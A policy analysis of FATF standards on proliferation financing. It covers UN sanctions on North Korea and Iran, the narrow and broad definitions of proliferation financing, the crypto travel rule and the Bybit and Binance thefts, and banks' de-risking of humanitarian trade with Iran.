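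This is probably one reason countries outside the FATF score so badly. Many are small and poor, and their officials spend their time fighting drug crime and corruption, which do more obvious damage at home. Large banks in FATF member countries also screen against American sanctions lists to protect their access to the dollar, so their governments get some credit for work the banks would have done anyway.

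### Checking names against an old list

Glocom also shows the limits of screening by name. The Reconnaissance General Bureau had been on the UN list since 2016, so any assets it controlled through Glocom should have been frozen. But Glocom itself was not listed, so a bank that screened its name would have found no match. The legal duty also covers hidden ownership. To find it, a bank has to investigate who controls each customer, and people who set up front companies lie about who controls them.

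The same software becomes less effective against North Korea every year, because the UN last added people and companies to its North Korea list in March 2018, bringing it to 80 people and 75 entities. American prosecutors linked the Foreign Trade Bank alone to over three times as many front companies as there were entities on the whole list.

Front companies are cheap to replace, and FATF warned in 2010 that targets might escape screening by changing their names. The rate at which listed front companies close or rename themselves is unknown, but if a quarter did so each year, only about 10 percent (0.75⁸) would still be using their listed names after eight years.

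The list is still worth screening against because ministries, large state banks and intelligence agencies seldom change their names, and a listing stops them from openly holding accounts abroad. A listing also gives investigators a legal basis for freezing a new front company's assets once they can prove who controls it.

The committee normally acts by consensus, so any member can keep a name off the list. In January 2022, China and Russia held up an American request to list five North Koreans. The United States and its allies have put many newer front companies on their own lists. A bank that depends on the dollar will probably screen against those lists too, but one that does little business in dollars may check only the UN list. Its government can still meet Recommendation 7 in full, because the standard doesn't require anyone to enforce another country's sanctions.

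The age of the North Korea list also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Assessors who visited a country in early 2025 could not time its response to a new North Korea listing, because there had been none for nearly seven years. They had to rely on the text of the law or on how quickly the country acted on terrorism listings. Later teams could time responses to the return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, when more than 100 people and entities came back under sanctions on a Saturday evening in New York. The EU formally reinstated its own measures the following Monday, although it had kept sanctions on many of those people and entities throughout.

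## The 2020 amendments and the dispute over what counts as proliferation financing

Before 2020 the FATF told countries to freeze the assets of people on UN sanctions lists, but not to assess how those people might evade a freeze. It added that duty in October 2020 by amending Recommendations 1 and 2. It defined the risk so narrowly that Iran later fell outside the definition for almost two years, and governments still disagree about whether to widen the definition.

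### What countries and firms must do

At a meeting in Fukuoka, Japan, in June 2019, the G20 called for stronger action on proliferation financing. The FATF agreed that month to work on its standards and later consulted the public on a draft, according to CFATF. The FATF adopted the final text on 23 October 2020.

Under the amended Recommendation 1, a government must identify its proliferation-financing risks, keep the assessment up to date and act to reduce them. It must also put an authority in charge of coordinating this work and share the assessment's results with banks and other firms. Recommendation 2 requires government agencies to cooperate and exchange information on proliferation financing. Evidence is often scattered among these agencies. For example, customs officers may know that a trading company ships vacuum pumps to odd addresses, while the financial intelligence unit knows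 only that a shell company paid for them.

Banks, lawyers, company-formation agents and other regulated firms must assess their own customers and services in the same way. The FATF extended this duty to cryptocurrency exchanges in June 2021. Firms can carry out the assessment within their existing sanctions programs. A government may exempt a type of business from the assessment if it proves that the risk is low, but an exempt business must still freeze a listed person's assets.

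FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation* (2021) breaks risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, though it does not prescribe a method for assessing it. Suppose a small country registers ships for foreign owners. A UN-listed North Korean shipping line is a threat. The country's vulnerability is that its registry never checks who owns the companies that apply. The consequence is that the shipping line earns money that can pay for missile parts. If the registry starts checking owners, the risk falls, and the risk that remains, such as from forged passports, is called residual risk.

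When the FATF issued its guidance on assessing proliferation-financing risk in June 2021, only the Cayman Islands, Gibraltar, Latvia, Portugal and the United States had published such an assessment. By 2025 most countries had completed or started one, but often not very thoroughly. In a FATF questionnaire that year, nearly half of the countries that replied did not confirm whether they had any vulnerabilities, and another six concluded that they had none. Some countries rated their vulnerability as low because they were far from any sanctioned state or did not trade with one. These reasons are fair but incomplete, because North Korea's front companies deliberately work through third countries where nobody expects to find them.

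Evaluators began grading countries on the new duties only in the round that started in 2024, so there is little evidence yet that the duties have changed anything.

### The narrow definition and the broad one

In Recommendation 1, FATF defines proliferation-financing risk as "strictly and only" the chance that someone will breach, evade or fail to implement the sanctions in Recommendation 7. A bank that never loads the UN's new names into its screening system fails to implement the sanctions, and a listed company that opens an account through a front company evades them. When it adopted the amendments, FATF (2020) expressly excluded broader counter-proliferation issues from their scope, including UN bans on financial services for particular goods.

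The FATF also has a much broader working definition, which it uses for research and advice but not to assess countries. The 2010 version covered any provision of funds or financial services used, even in part, to make, buy, move, store or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, their delivery systems or related materials. The activity had to break national law or, where applicable, an international obligation.

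The FATF reworded this definition in 2021. The new wording includes raising and moving money, which helps it cover a state like North Korea that steals funds long before it spends them on missiles. It also drops the reference to breaking the law, which gave the 2010 version at least some test of whose weapons are illegitimate. Any broad definition needs such a test. Read literally, the 2021 wording covers a French official who budgets for France's own nuclear warheads, although nobody intends it to.

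The narrow definition can cover payments that the broad one does not. It depends on who receives the money, so paying a listed company for a shipment of tea is a breach. That payment would probably fall outside the broad definition, which applies to anyone but depends on what the money is for, so somebody has to show a connection with a weapon.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, soon after investigators exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw financing those attempts. States must also control exports of sensitive goods and the funds and services that support those exports. In November 2022 the Council extended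 the mandate of the resolution's monitoring committee by ten years.

Resolution 1540 has no list of names for banks to screen against and does not order any asset freezes. This is probably the main reason it didn't fit into Recommendation 7. The FATF's policy team of 2008 to 2010 took its mandate from the resolution, but the interpretive note to Recommendation 7 treats the resolution's obligations as entirely separate. All UN members therefore have a legal duty to ban some kinds of proliferation financing that the FATF does not check under its proliferation standards.

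### Four hard cases

| Case | FATF's "risk" | 2010 definition | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Iranian agent buys missile parts in 2024 | No | Yes, if the missile is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the deal breaks a law | Export controls may apply; the ban on non-state actors does not if the agent works for the state |
| A Russian firm sells fuel to North Korea and a UN-listed bank pays for it | Yes | Only if the fuel supports the weapons program | Probably not |
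| A terrorist group pays for a pathogen to use as a weapon | No | Yes | Yes |
| A drug cartel launders its fentanyl profits | No | No, unless someone plans to use the drug as a weapon | No, with the same exception |

The UN's asset freezes on Iranians had lapsed by 2024 and were still not in force in April 2025, when the US Treasury sanctioned a network of 12 people and companies over exports of missile-propellant ingredients to Iran. Recommendation 7 therefore did not require banks in other countries to stop the network's payments. The broad definition of proliferation financing might have covered those payments, but Iran says its missiles carry only conventional warheads, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the missiles were meant to carry nuclear, chemical or biological ones.

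Some of Russia's trade with North Korea falls within the narrow definition. U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026) alleges that Russia's central bank organized the scheme that gave two UN-listed North Korean banks accounts in South Ossetia. North Korean representatives had millions of dollars and rubles delivered in banknotes, and at least some of the accounts paid for Russian fuel. The arrangement clearly breached the asset freeze, regardless of what the fuel was for.

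The narrow definition does not cover Russia's own weapons purchases. In a case that FATF described in 2025, Spanish police investigated the diversion to Russia of more than €800,000 worth of chemicals, including precursors of chemical weapons. The United States has accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, so these chemicals were a more direct weapons risk than most North Korean wages or fuel bills. The case still falls outside the narrow definition because the diversion broke EU sanctions, not UN ones.

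Other FATF standards fill most of this gap for terrorists, because countries must make terrorist financing a crime and freeze the assets of UN-listed terrorists. Those standards might not cover a blackmailer, or a broker like A.Q. Khan who sells to anyone for profit. Changing the definition of proliferation financing would probably not help a bank much in either case, because a pathogen can be cheap and the payment may look like an ordinary laboratory purchase.

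In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Treasury assessment defines such weapons as biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological "or other destructive devices that can cause mass casualties". It includes a section on drug cartels and notes that two milligrams of fentanyl can kill.

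Cartels sell fentanyl for profit and want their customers to live and keep buying, even though the drug has caused mass deaths. Calling the proceeds proliferation financing adds little, because laundering drug money is already a crime and banks already look for it. The Treasury refers readers to its separate assessment of money laundering for details of how the cartels' money moves. The label could do some harm if it takes compliance staff away from the much rarer payments for weapons parts.

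### How UN listings move the boundary

Recommendation 7 covered Iran from the beginning, because the Security Council had been freezing Iranian assets since 2006. After the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council replaced its earlier resolutions with Resolution 2231, which kept some of the freezes until October 2023. These expired on schedule, even though Iran was enriching uranium well beyond the deal's limits.

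For the next 23 months Recommendation 7 applied only to North Korea. A bank's legal duties toward an Iranian missile company depended on which national sanctions applied to it. American and European banks still had long lists of Iranian names, while a bank in a country that enforced only UN sanctions had none under this rule. The threat from Iran grew while the FATF's definition did not cover it. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency expressed serious concern about the country's growing stock of highly enriched uranium.

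On 29 October 2025 the FATF confirmed that six UN resolutions on Iran from 2006 to 2010 had applied again since 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. Four of them contain asset freezes. The interpretive note already covers any current or future UN resolution that orders such freezes over weapons of mass destruction, so the FATF did not have to vote to bring Iran back under the standards. It made only minor changes to the references in them.

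Iran's place on the blacklist did not depend on any of this, and the countermeasures stayed in force throughout the gap.

### Snapback and the governments that reject it

Resolution 2231 set out the procedure that brought the sanctions back:

1. A party to the nuclear deal notifies the Security Council that another party has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions.
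3. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return automatically.

This reverses the usual effect of a veto. Russia or China can normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but under snapback no one could veto the return of earlier sanctions, and any permanent member could veto continued relief. No veto was needed, because on 19 September 2025 only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief and nine voted against. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay snapback by six months failed by the same margin.

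Russia and China say the sanctions never legally returned. They argue that Britain, France and Germany had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, so their notification was invalid. In October 2025 the two governments joined Iran in a letter to the UN declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired on the 18th.

The right to use snapback had also been disputed in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger it and 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, mainly because President Trump had pulled out of the deal two years earlier. The three European governments had never left the deal, so their case in 2025 was much stronger. Snapback was also designed to work without Russian or Chinese consent, so critics of the European move have to explain why those two countries' objections should stop it.

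The disagreement matters for banks because a UN freeze binds them only through national law. If a government refuses to recognize the restored list, a bank there can keep a listed Iranian company's account open without breaking local law. It may still close the account to protect its access to the dollar, but it has much less reason to do so if the account holds only renminbi or rubles.

China's position is especially important because so much Iranian money already passes through Chinese banks. The U.S. Treasury cites a FinCEN analysis in which suspected Iranian shell companies sent about $4.2 billion, 89 percent of it from accounts in China that Hong Kong entities operated. This one set of transactions may not be typical of Iran's trade, but it suggests that enforcement may be weakest where a freeze would block the most money.

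The FATF can put some pressure on governments that ignore the restored list. It has said that assessors already include the Iranian resolutions when they grade countries on Recommendation 7. China is a member, but it could not remove a poor grade without the other members' agreement. But failing Recommendation 7 is far from enough by itself to trigger a review, so China could probably fail it without serious consequences.

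### The case for a narrow definition

A UN listing gives a bank a legal basis for freezing somebody's money. National lists don't have the same standing abroad, and many governments object to enforcing American sanctions. FATF was careful about this in its 2025 report, which described evasion of American and European sanctions at length but stated that it did not endorse those sanctions or add to anyone's duties under Recommendation 7.

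A narrow definition also spares the FATF from deciding whose weapons are legitimate. The American assessment lists Pakistan's long-range missile program as a concern, although the UN has no proliferation sanctions on Pakistan. Pakistan would reasonably ask why its missiles count and India's don't. Because the FATF works by consensus, such a dispute could stop it from agreeing on anything.

Banks also need clear duties. They told the FATF's policy team that they can act on a list of names much more easily than they can judge goods, and the FATF warned in 2010 that asking too much of them could create an "undesired *de facto* embargo". The fentanyl order is another reason for caution, because if each government can decide what a weapon of mass destruction is, the term can expand to cover whatever worries its voters most.

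### The case for a broader one

Supporters of a broader definition can point to the 23 months when the standard did not cover Iran's program, one of the two it was written for, even as Iran stockpiled highly enriched uranium. The Security Council can't be relied on to close such gaps, since Russia and China can block new sanctions regimes and new names on existing sanctions lists. Snapback worked only because diplomats had written it into a resolution ten years earlier, and no equivalent exists for any other country.

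Many governments already look beyond the UN lists, and RUSI's *Guide to Conducting a National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2024) helps them by covering a range of threats. FATF's 2021 guidance allows countries to assess wider risks, and FATF acknowledged that this could help them understand the narrower risk its standards cover. But assessors do not consider this extra work, so a country's ratings are the same whether or not it assesses wider risks, such as those involving Russia.

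Different definitions also hinder investigations. When police in one country ask another for the bank records of a company that bought missile parts for Iran, the second country may have no power to seize the records if it does not treat the purchase as a crime. FATF found that differences between legal systems and sanctions programs were the main obstacle to international cooperation in these cases.

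Much of the dispute arises because governments want to use the same definition for two purposes. A bank needs a list to know exactly when it must freeze an account. But a government doesn't need one to decide what its customs officers and investigators should look for, and it would be foolish to ignore a weapons program just because the Security Council is deadlocked. The FATF could keep the duty to freeze as it is and separately grade countries on how well they understand the wider threat.

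The FATF could also check whether countries have outlawed the financing that Resolution 1540 requires them to outlaw. Russia and China have already accepted this obligation, since the Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously. The ban applies only to non-state actors, so this check would still leave a gap for state programs, though the resolution's export-control requirements would cover part of it.

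### The proposal for an official definition

The FATF's June 2025 report grew out of a project it began after the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea closed. It contains 40 case studies and typologies on Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards*. In the report, the FATF proposed that it consider comparing countries' risk assessments within three years, and then use the results to consider adding an official definition of proliferation financing to its glossary within five years, by mid-2030.

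The timetable is slow, and the word "consider" does not commit anyone to act. But waiting for the review makes some sense, because it would show which threats countries encounter and whether the wider assessments find anything that the narrow ones miss. A glossary entry alone would not require anyone to freeze more assets. To change what governments and banks must do, the FATF would also have to amend Recommendation 1, where the words "strictly and only" now rule out a wider reading.

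## North Korean cryptocurrency theft and the travel rule

Asset freezes and countermeasures only work if a bank or another firm handles the sanctioned party's money. Cryptocurrency can move without one, and North Korea has stolen billions of dollars' worth. The FATF responded by giving cryptocurrency exchanges the duties of banks, including the travel rule, which requires them to send identifying details with a transfer. Most large markets have adopted the rule. It did little to hinder the hackers who took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, because they mostly avoided the firms it covers. Companies that can freeze the tokens they issue have stopped far more stolen money than the rule has.

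### How exchanges came under the bank rules

A cryptocurrency payment is an entry in a public ledger called a blockchain. The entry moves coins from one address to another, and anyone who knows an address's secret key can spend the coins it holds. People who keep their own keys have a private wallet, which the FATF calls an unhosted wallet, and can make payments without a bank. Many others leave their coins with an exchange, which holds the keys and swaps coins for ordinary money.

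In October 2018 the FATF amended Recommendation 15, on new technologies, to cover exchanges and other virtual asset service providers, and in June 2019 it added an interpretive note. A country must either ban these businesses or license or register the firms located there and supervise them. Like banks, the firms must identify customers, report suspicious transactions and freeze the assets of people on UN sanctions lists. The rules do not cover people who use their own wallets or programmers who only write software.

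### What must travel with a transfer

The travel rule applies Recommendation 16, the FATF's standard on bank transfers, to virtual assets. The sending exchange must give the receiving exchange:

- the payer's name, and account number or wallet address;
- one further detail about the payer, which can be a street address, a national identity number, a customer number, or a date and place of birth;
- the payee's name, and account number or wallet address.

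The sending exchange verifies the payer's details, and the receiving exchange verifies the payee's. Countries may require the full list only for transfers above $1,000 or €1,000. For smaller transfers, exchanges still send the names and wallet addresses but don't have to verify them unless something looks suspicious. The American rule starts at $3,000, while the EU has applied its rule to transfers of any size between exchanges since December 2024.

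In June 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 16. The standard information for cross-border payments above $1,000 between individuals will be the payer's name, address and date of birth. Banks will also need tools against fraud and error, such as a check that the payee's name matches the account. Countries have until the end of 2030 to make these changes, and the FATF did not approve a public consultation on guidance until June 2026. Exchanges will probably face similar requirements, though the revision mainly targets fraud against bank customers.

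### One transfer to several destinations

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben $5,000 in a token tied to the dollar. She has an account at Exchange A, and he has one at Exchange B. Both exchanges are in countries that enforce the rule.

1. Ana gives Exchange A Ben's name and the address of his wallet at Exchange B.
2. Exchange A screens both names against sanctions lists. It also has to find out who runs the address, because the address itself doesn't show this. It can ask Ana, ask Exchange B or pay a firm that analyzes blockchains.
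3. Exchange A checks that Exchange B is a legitimate business and sends it the required details over a private messaging system. The names do not go on the public ledger.
4. Exchange A sends the tokens, which arrive within minutes.
5. Exchange B confirms that the address belongs to a customer named Ben, screens Ana's name and looks for gaps in the details. It can't stop the tokens from arriving, but it can decline to credit them to Ben, send them back, or freeze them if either person is on a sanctions list.

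A bank can reject a payment order before any money moves, but nobody can recall a blockchain transfer, so the sender and recipient details need to arrive before the tokens or with them.

Other versions of the same transfer leave more unchecked.

| Transfer | What Exchange A does | What happens at the other end | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 to Ben's account at Exchange B | Sends names and wallet addresses | Exchange B screens the names | Ana can split a large sum into small ones, though Exchange A should notice the pattern |
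| $5,000 to Ben's private wallet | Asks Ana who owns the wallet, screens the name and keeps a record | No firm receives the details | Exchange A mostly has to take Ana's word |
| $5,000 to an exchange in a country without the rule | Collects the same details, assesses the other exchange and decides whether to go ahead | The other exchange may have no system for receiving the details and no duty to check them | "Ben" may be a false name |
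| $5,000 from Ana's private wallet to Ben's | Nothing | Nothing | No firm is involved |

The gaps also affect incoming transfers. If an exchange in a country without the rule sends tokens to one of Exchange A's customers, they may arrive with no details about the sender. Exchange A must then either annoy a customer who is probably honest or credit money from an unknown source.

### The Bybit theft

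On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, approved what they thought was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Hackers had tampered with the outside software that showed staff what they were signing, so the approval gave the hackers control of a wallet holding ether, the main coin of the Ethereum blockchain.

Five days later the FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. The FBI said the hackers had already converted part of the stolen funds into bitcoin and other assets and spread it over thousands of addresses on several blockchains (BusinessWorld, *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack*, 2025).

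The hackers relied heavily on services that swap one coin for another without opening customer accounts. The most important was THORChain, a network run by many independent operators. A few of them voted to halt trading in ether after the theft, and others reversed the decision within the hour. Another service, eXch, refused at first to block the money. German police seized its servers and €34 million in cryptocurrency at the end of April.

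Bybit offered a tenth of any recovered money to whoever helped freeze or return it. Analytics firms traced the coins, and the FBI published addresses for exchanges to block. Even so, the FATF reported that only 3.8 percent of the stolen $1.46 billion, about $55 million, had been recovered.

| Stage | Did FATF duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Hackers take over the wallet | No. The FATF sets no standards for computer security, and the hackers were not Bybit's customers |
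| They move coins between private wallets | No firm had a duty to check |
| They swap coins through decentralized services | Only if a person or company controls the service |
| They deposit coins at an exchange | Yes, including customer checks. The travel rule applies only if the coins came from another exchange or a financial institution |
| Brokers pay out ordinary money | Yes on paper, but some brokers work without a license |

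In principle, the duty to freeze assets applied at every stage. The US government says the hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which is on the UN sanctions list. But people can't apply a freeze to an address until they know who controls it, and the hackers kept moving to new addresses.

### Why more money was frozen after the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took far more, about $6.36 billion, from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The money left its wallets on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The FBI again blamed TraderTraitor, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) described how American agencies asked exchanges and decentralized finance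 companies to block a published list of addresses while the hackers made thousands of seemingly automated transactions.

The response was much more effective this time. Stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum Security Council froze nearly $2.7 billion. Stablecoins are tokens tied to the dollar or another currency, and the council is an elected committee with emergency powers over a network built on Ethereum. By 23 November, American officials had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The department also began forfeiture proceedings for more than $1.1 billion.

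That $2.9 billion is about 46 percent of the loss, compared with 3.8 percent at Bybit. The figures are not fully comparable because some frozen money may never be returned to its owner, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. The main reason is probably the type of asset stolen. A stablecoin issuer can usually block its tokens at any address, including a private wallet that the travel rule doesn't reach, but nobody can block ether or bitcoin this way. TRM Labs estimated that the attacker still held $2.4 billion, all in assets with no issuer to freeze them.

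After the Bybit theft, Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the analytics firm Elliptic, argued that such crimes would become less frequent if they were harder to profit from, according to Security Affairs' *FBI: North Korea-linked TraderTraitor is responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit hack*. This is plausible, but the Binance freezes are unlikely to have that effect, because the hackers lost nearly half of what they took and still kept more than the total stolen from Bybit.

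### Counting and attributing the thefts

The MSMT, the group of 11 countries that took over the UN Panel's work, counted at least $1.65 billion in North Korean cryptocurrency thefts from January to September 2025. The analytics firm Chainalysis put the full-year total at about $2 billion. TRM Labs had counted $7.4 billion in thefts for 2026 by 30 October, or 85 percent of everything stolen in cryptocurrency hacks worldwide. Chainalysis put the share at nearly 89 percent (Lee, 2026, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*).

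A few huge thefts dominate these totals. TRM Labs had counted only $643 million for the first half of 2026, according to a July report by the Thai news site RYT9. Binance alone accounts for 86 percent of the 2026 figure. An annual total is therefore a poor guide to whether exchanges and regulators are getting better at stopping North Korean thefts.

The totals also depend on who attributes each theft, and how. Analysts mainly trace the coins on the public ledger. If money from a new theft reaches an address that already holds money from an old one, the same people probably control both sums. Investigators found such a link between the Bybit theft and an earlier one from the exchange Phemex. Analysts also look for familiar laundering habits, and governments can add malware samples and intelligence that they seldom publish.

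The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for both the Bybit and Binance thefts. The evidence of North Korean involvement was thinner in the September 2026 theft of $351.6 million from Bitget, an exchange based in the Seychelles. Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* that the company's head named North Korea as the likely culprit within a day. An exchange has some reason to prefer that explanation, since losing to a government's hackers is less embarrassing than losing to less capable ones.

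### Who has adopted the rule

In its seventh update on virtual assets, the FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 responding jurisdictions (83 percent) had passed the travel rule into law, up from 73 percent in 2025. Of those 91, 55 had not yet issued findings or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action over the rule (60 percent, though the update's summary says "almost half"). The other 36 had taken such action, out of 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's whole network.

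Governments reported these figures themselves. Assessors found lower compliance, with only 43 of 149 jurisdictions meeting or mostly meeting the criterion that includes the travel rule. Only the Bahamas complies fully with Recommendation 15, and 97 jurisdictions are partially compliant or non-compliant. Some of the assessments are several years old, so actual compliance is probably between the self-reported and assessed levels.

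Coverage looks better when measured by market size. The FATF lists 69 jurisdictions that make up about 97 percent of the market. Of these, 55 say they have enacted the travel rule and six say they ban the business altogether. Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam have not enacted it, and Russia is among four still working on it.

Large sums can pass through a single weakly supervised country. Huione Group, a financial conglomerate based in Cambodia, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. In October 2025 the US Treasury acted against Huione under section 311, the provision it had used against Banco Delta Asia twenty years earlier.

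### The FATF's 2026 proposals

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of programs on a blockchain that let people trade or lend without handing their coins to a company. The FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) addresses when somebody is responsible for such a program. According to HSF Kramer's *Fintech roundup* (2026), Recommendation 15 applies if a person or company has control or sufficient influence over the program, and the report lists signs of control.

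Few governments have used this test. In the FATF survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi service that qualified, and only two had licensed or registered one.

The report recommends that governments require or encourage DeFi projects to build sanctions screening and proof of identity into their programs or websites, according to PYMNTS's *FATF Warns 'DeFi' Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules*. Where nobody controls a project, it recommends that regulators concentrate on the surrounding businesses, such as stablecoin issuers, exchanges and website operators. Built-in screening would work for a project whose owners fear a regulator, but the code is often public, so anyone can publish a copy without the checks. Pressure on the surrounding businesses looks more promising, given how much stablecoin issuers froze after the Binance theft. The Arbitrum committee's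 part in those freezes also supports the FATF's suspicion that some "decentralized" systems have people who can intervene.

More than 250 stablecoins, worth over $300 billion in total, were in circulation by mid-2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Financial Action Task Force released report on regulatory recommendations for stablecoins* (2026). The FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) covers tokens that people transfer directly between private wallets. It encourages countries to apply anti-money-laundering duties to issuers, intermediaries and custodians. In July the FATF added that countries should make sure issuers have the technical means to obey lawful freeze orders.

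Some issuers will try to avoid this. After another company froze $29 million in a wallet linked to Huione, Huione launched its own dollar-linked token and advertised it as immune to freezing. Most people have good reason to distrust a token from such an issuer, which limits its usefulness for savings, but a launderer may need to hold it for only a few hours.

### Iranian use of exchanges

Iranians use cryptocurrency mainly for trade and savings, so a large share of their money passes through exchanges that keep customer records. Reuters reported in 2022 that Binance had processed about $8 billion in Iranian transactions since 2018, nearly all of it with Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American law and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Prosecutors said its system had matched at least $898 million in trades between American customers and people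 in Iran.

The travel rule is more useful for transfers from the Iranian exchange Nobitex than against hackers. If Nobitex sent accurate payer information, the receiving exchange would learn that the payer was in Iran, and missing information would itself be a warning sign. The countermeasures of February 2026 give exchanges another reason to refuse such transfers.

But an Iranian customer can move coins to a private wallet first, or use an exchange with no visible tie to Iran. In January 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two exchanges registered in Britain, Zedcex and Zedxion, which it linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A compliance officer who checked only where they were incorporated would have missed any connection to Iran.

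### Privacy, cost and the public ledger

Travel-rule data can expose more about a customer than the same details on a bank transfer. An exchange that learns a customer's wallet address can read that address's whole history on the public ledger, while a bank can't use an account number to look up a customer's other payments. Anyone who steals the exchange's files can read the same history. In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff for customers' data. Kidnappers have also attacked people known to own cryptocurrency. The Coinbase data did not come from travel-rule messages, but the rule makes more companies hold similar records.

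Exchanges also have to pay for messaging systems, which do not all work with one another, and for vetting every other exchange they deal with. Much of this cost is the same for a business of any size, so it burdens small exchanges most. The FATF notes that some offshore exchanges use their lower compliance costs to charge lower prices, which can draw customers away from exchanges that follow the rules.

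Supporters of regulation reply that cryptocurrency is easier to trace than cash because its ledger is public. After the Binance theft, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told the Associated Press that investigators could follow the funds "in real time", ABC News reported.

This reply is correct, but it only partly justifies the travel rule. The ledger shows addresses without names, so investigators need an exchange's records to learn who cashed out. They can often get those records through ordinary customer checks and a court order. The travel rule adds a chance to screen names before the money reaches the customer, and it can spare investigators a slow request to a foreign government. These benefits matter against an Iranian trading company with an exchange account, but much less against thieves who stay in private wallets until the last step. Tracing stolen coins also doesn't recover them. Two months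 after the Bybit theft, investigators could still follow most of the coins, but almost none had been recovered.

Customer checks at the exchanges and brokers that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, together with freezing powers at stablecoin issuers, would probably do more against North Korea than wider use of the travel rule. Freezing powers also carry a risk, because issuers can block tokens within minutes and a government could demand that they do this to dissidents as well as thieves.

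## Banks' withdrawal and humanitarian trade with Iran

American sanctions on Iran exempt most food and medicine, and the FATF does not ask countries to stop selling them. But many banks refuse any payment linked to Iran, even for plainly legal goods. Regulators call it de-risking when a bank drops a whole class of customers or countries instead of judging the risk of each. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, de-risking made some medicines harder to find in Iran, especially those for rare diseases. Governments tried several workarounds, but none is known to have enabled much trade.

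### What the exemption covers

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has issued general licenses that allow sales of food, medicine and basic medical supplies to Iran, and payments for them, without an application. According to Human Rights Watch's *Maximum Pressure* (2019), these licenses exclude some vaccines, medical devices and equipped ambulances because of possible military uses. American exporters can apply for a specific license instead, but between October 2014 and September 2016 OFAC granted only 556 of 1,595 applications for humanitarian trade.

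The exemption also does not apply if anyone the United States has sanctioned over terrorism or weapons of mass destruction takes part in the sale. Banks find this condition hard to check because the Revolutionary Guards control companies across the Iranian economy, often through fronts. In September 2019 the United States also sanctioned Iran's central bank over terrorism. Drug importers can hardly avoid the central bank because it allocates the country's foreign currency.

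For *The Humanitarian Gap in the Global Sanctions Regime*, Mallard, Sabet and Sun (2020) interviewed about 80 compliance officers, regulators and sanctions specialists. Many told them that banks had stopped judging Iranian payments case by case and now wanted no risk at all. The main reason was fear of American fines. Some banks had also promised US prosecutors in settlements that they would stay out of sanctioned countries. American citizens who work for a foreign bank can face criminal charges for handling an Iranian payment without the right license. Large banks also pressed smaller ones to drop Iranian customers, so even a local bank with no American business of its own could have reason to refuse them.

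### One shipment of medicine

*The Anatomy of Humanitarian Trade With Iran* (Cullis and Handjani 2019) describes how a humanitarian sale works. A German company might, for example, sell a cancer drug worth €400,000 to a private importer in Tehran.

1. **Contract.** The German company screens the importer, its owners and its directors against American, EU and UN sanctions lists. The two sides agree on a price in euros, to keep the payment out of New York. The company also asks its own bank whether it will accept the money, and the bank may refuse.
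2. **Letter of credit.** The importer asks a small private Iranian bank for a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay the seller once it presents the shipping documents. Only a handful of Iranian banks still have foreign partners that will honor one.
3. **Currency.** The importer collects approvals from several ministries, and its bank asks the central bank for €400,000. The importer pays for the euros in rials at a subsidized rate.
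4. **Release of the money.** Iran's oil earnings sit in banks in the countries that bought the oil. One of those banks has to release the €400,000, and it may refuse.
5. **Transfer.** A Turkish or European bank that holds an account for the Iranian one passes the money on. It may refuse, or spend weeks asking who owns the importer.
6. **Payment.** The German company's bank credits the money. It can still refuse at this point, even if it agreed at the start and the drugs are already on their way.

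The sale needs the consent of about three foreign banks, each of which earns only a small fee. Delays add to the cost because the importer pays interest of 18 to 25 percent a year on its loan, according to Cullis and Handjani. At 20 percent, a four-month delay adds about €27,000, or nearly 7 percent, to the cost of this order, and the importer passes that on to patients.

*Impacts of international sanctions on Iranian pharmaceutical market* (Cheraghali, 2013) found that Iranian companies had to pay for medicines in advance or find money offshore at high risk during an earlier round of sanctions. Advance payment protects the seller from a refusal at the last step, but the importer loses its money if the goods never arrive.

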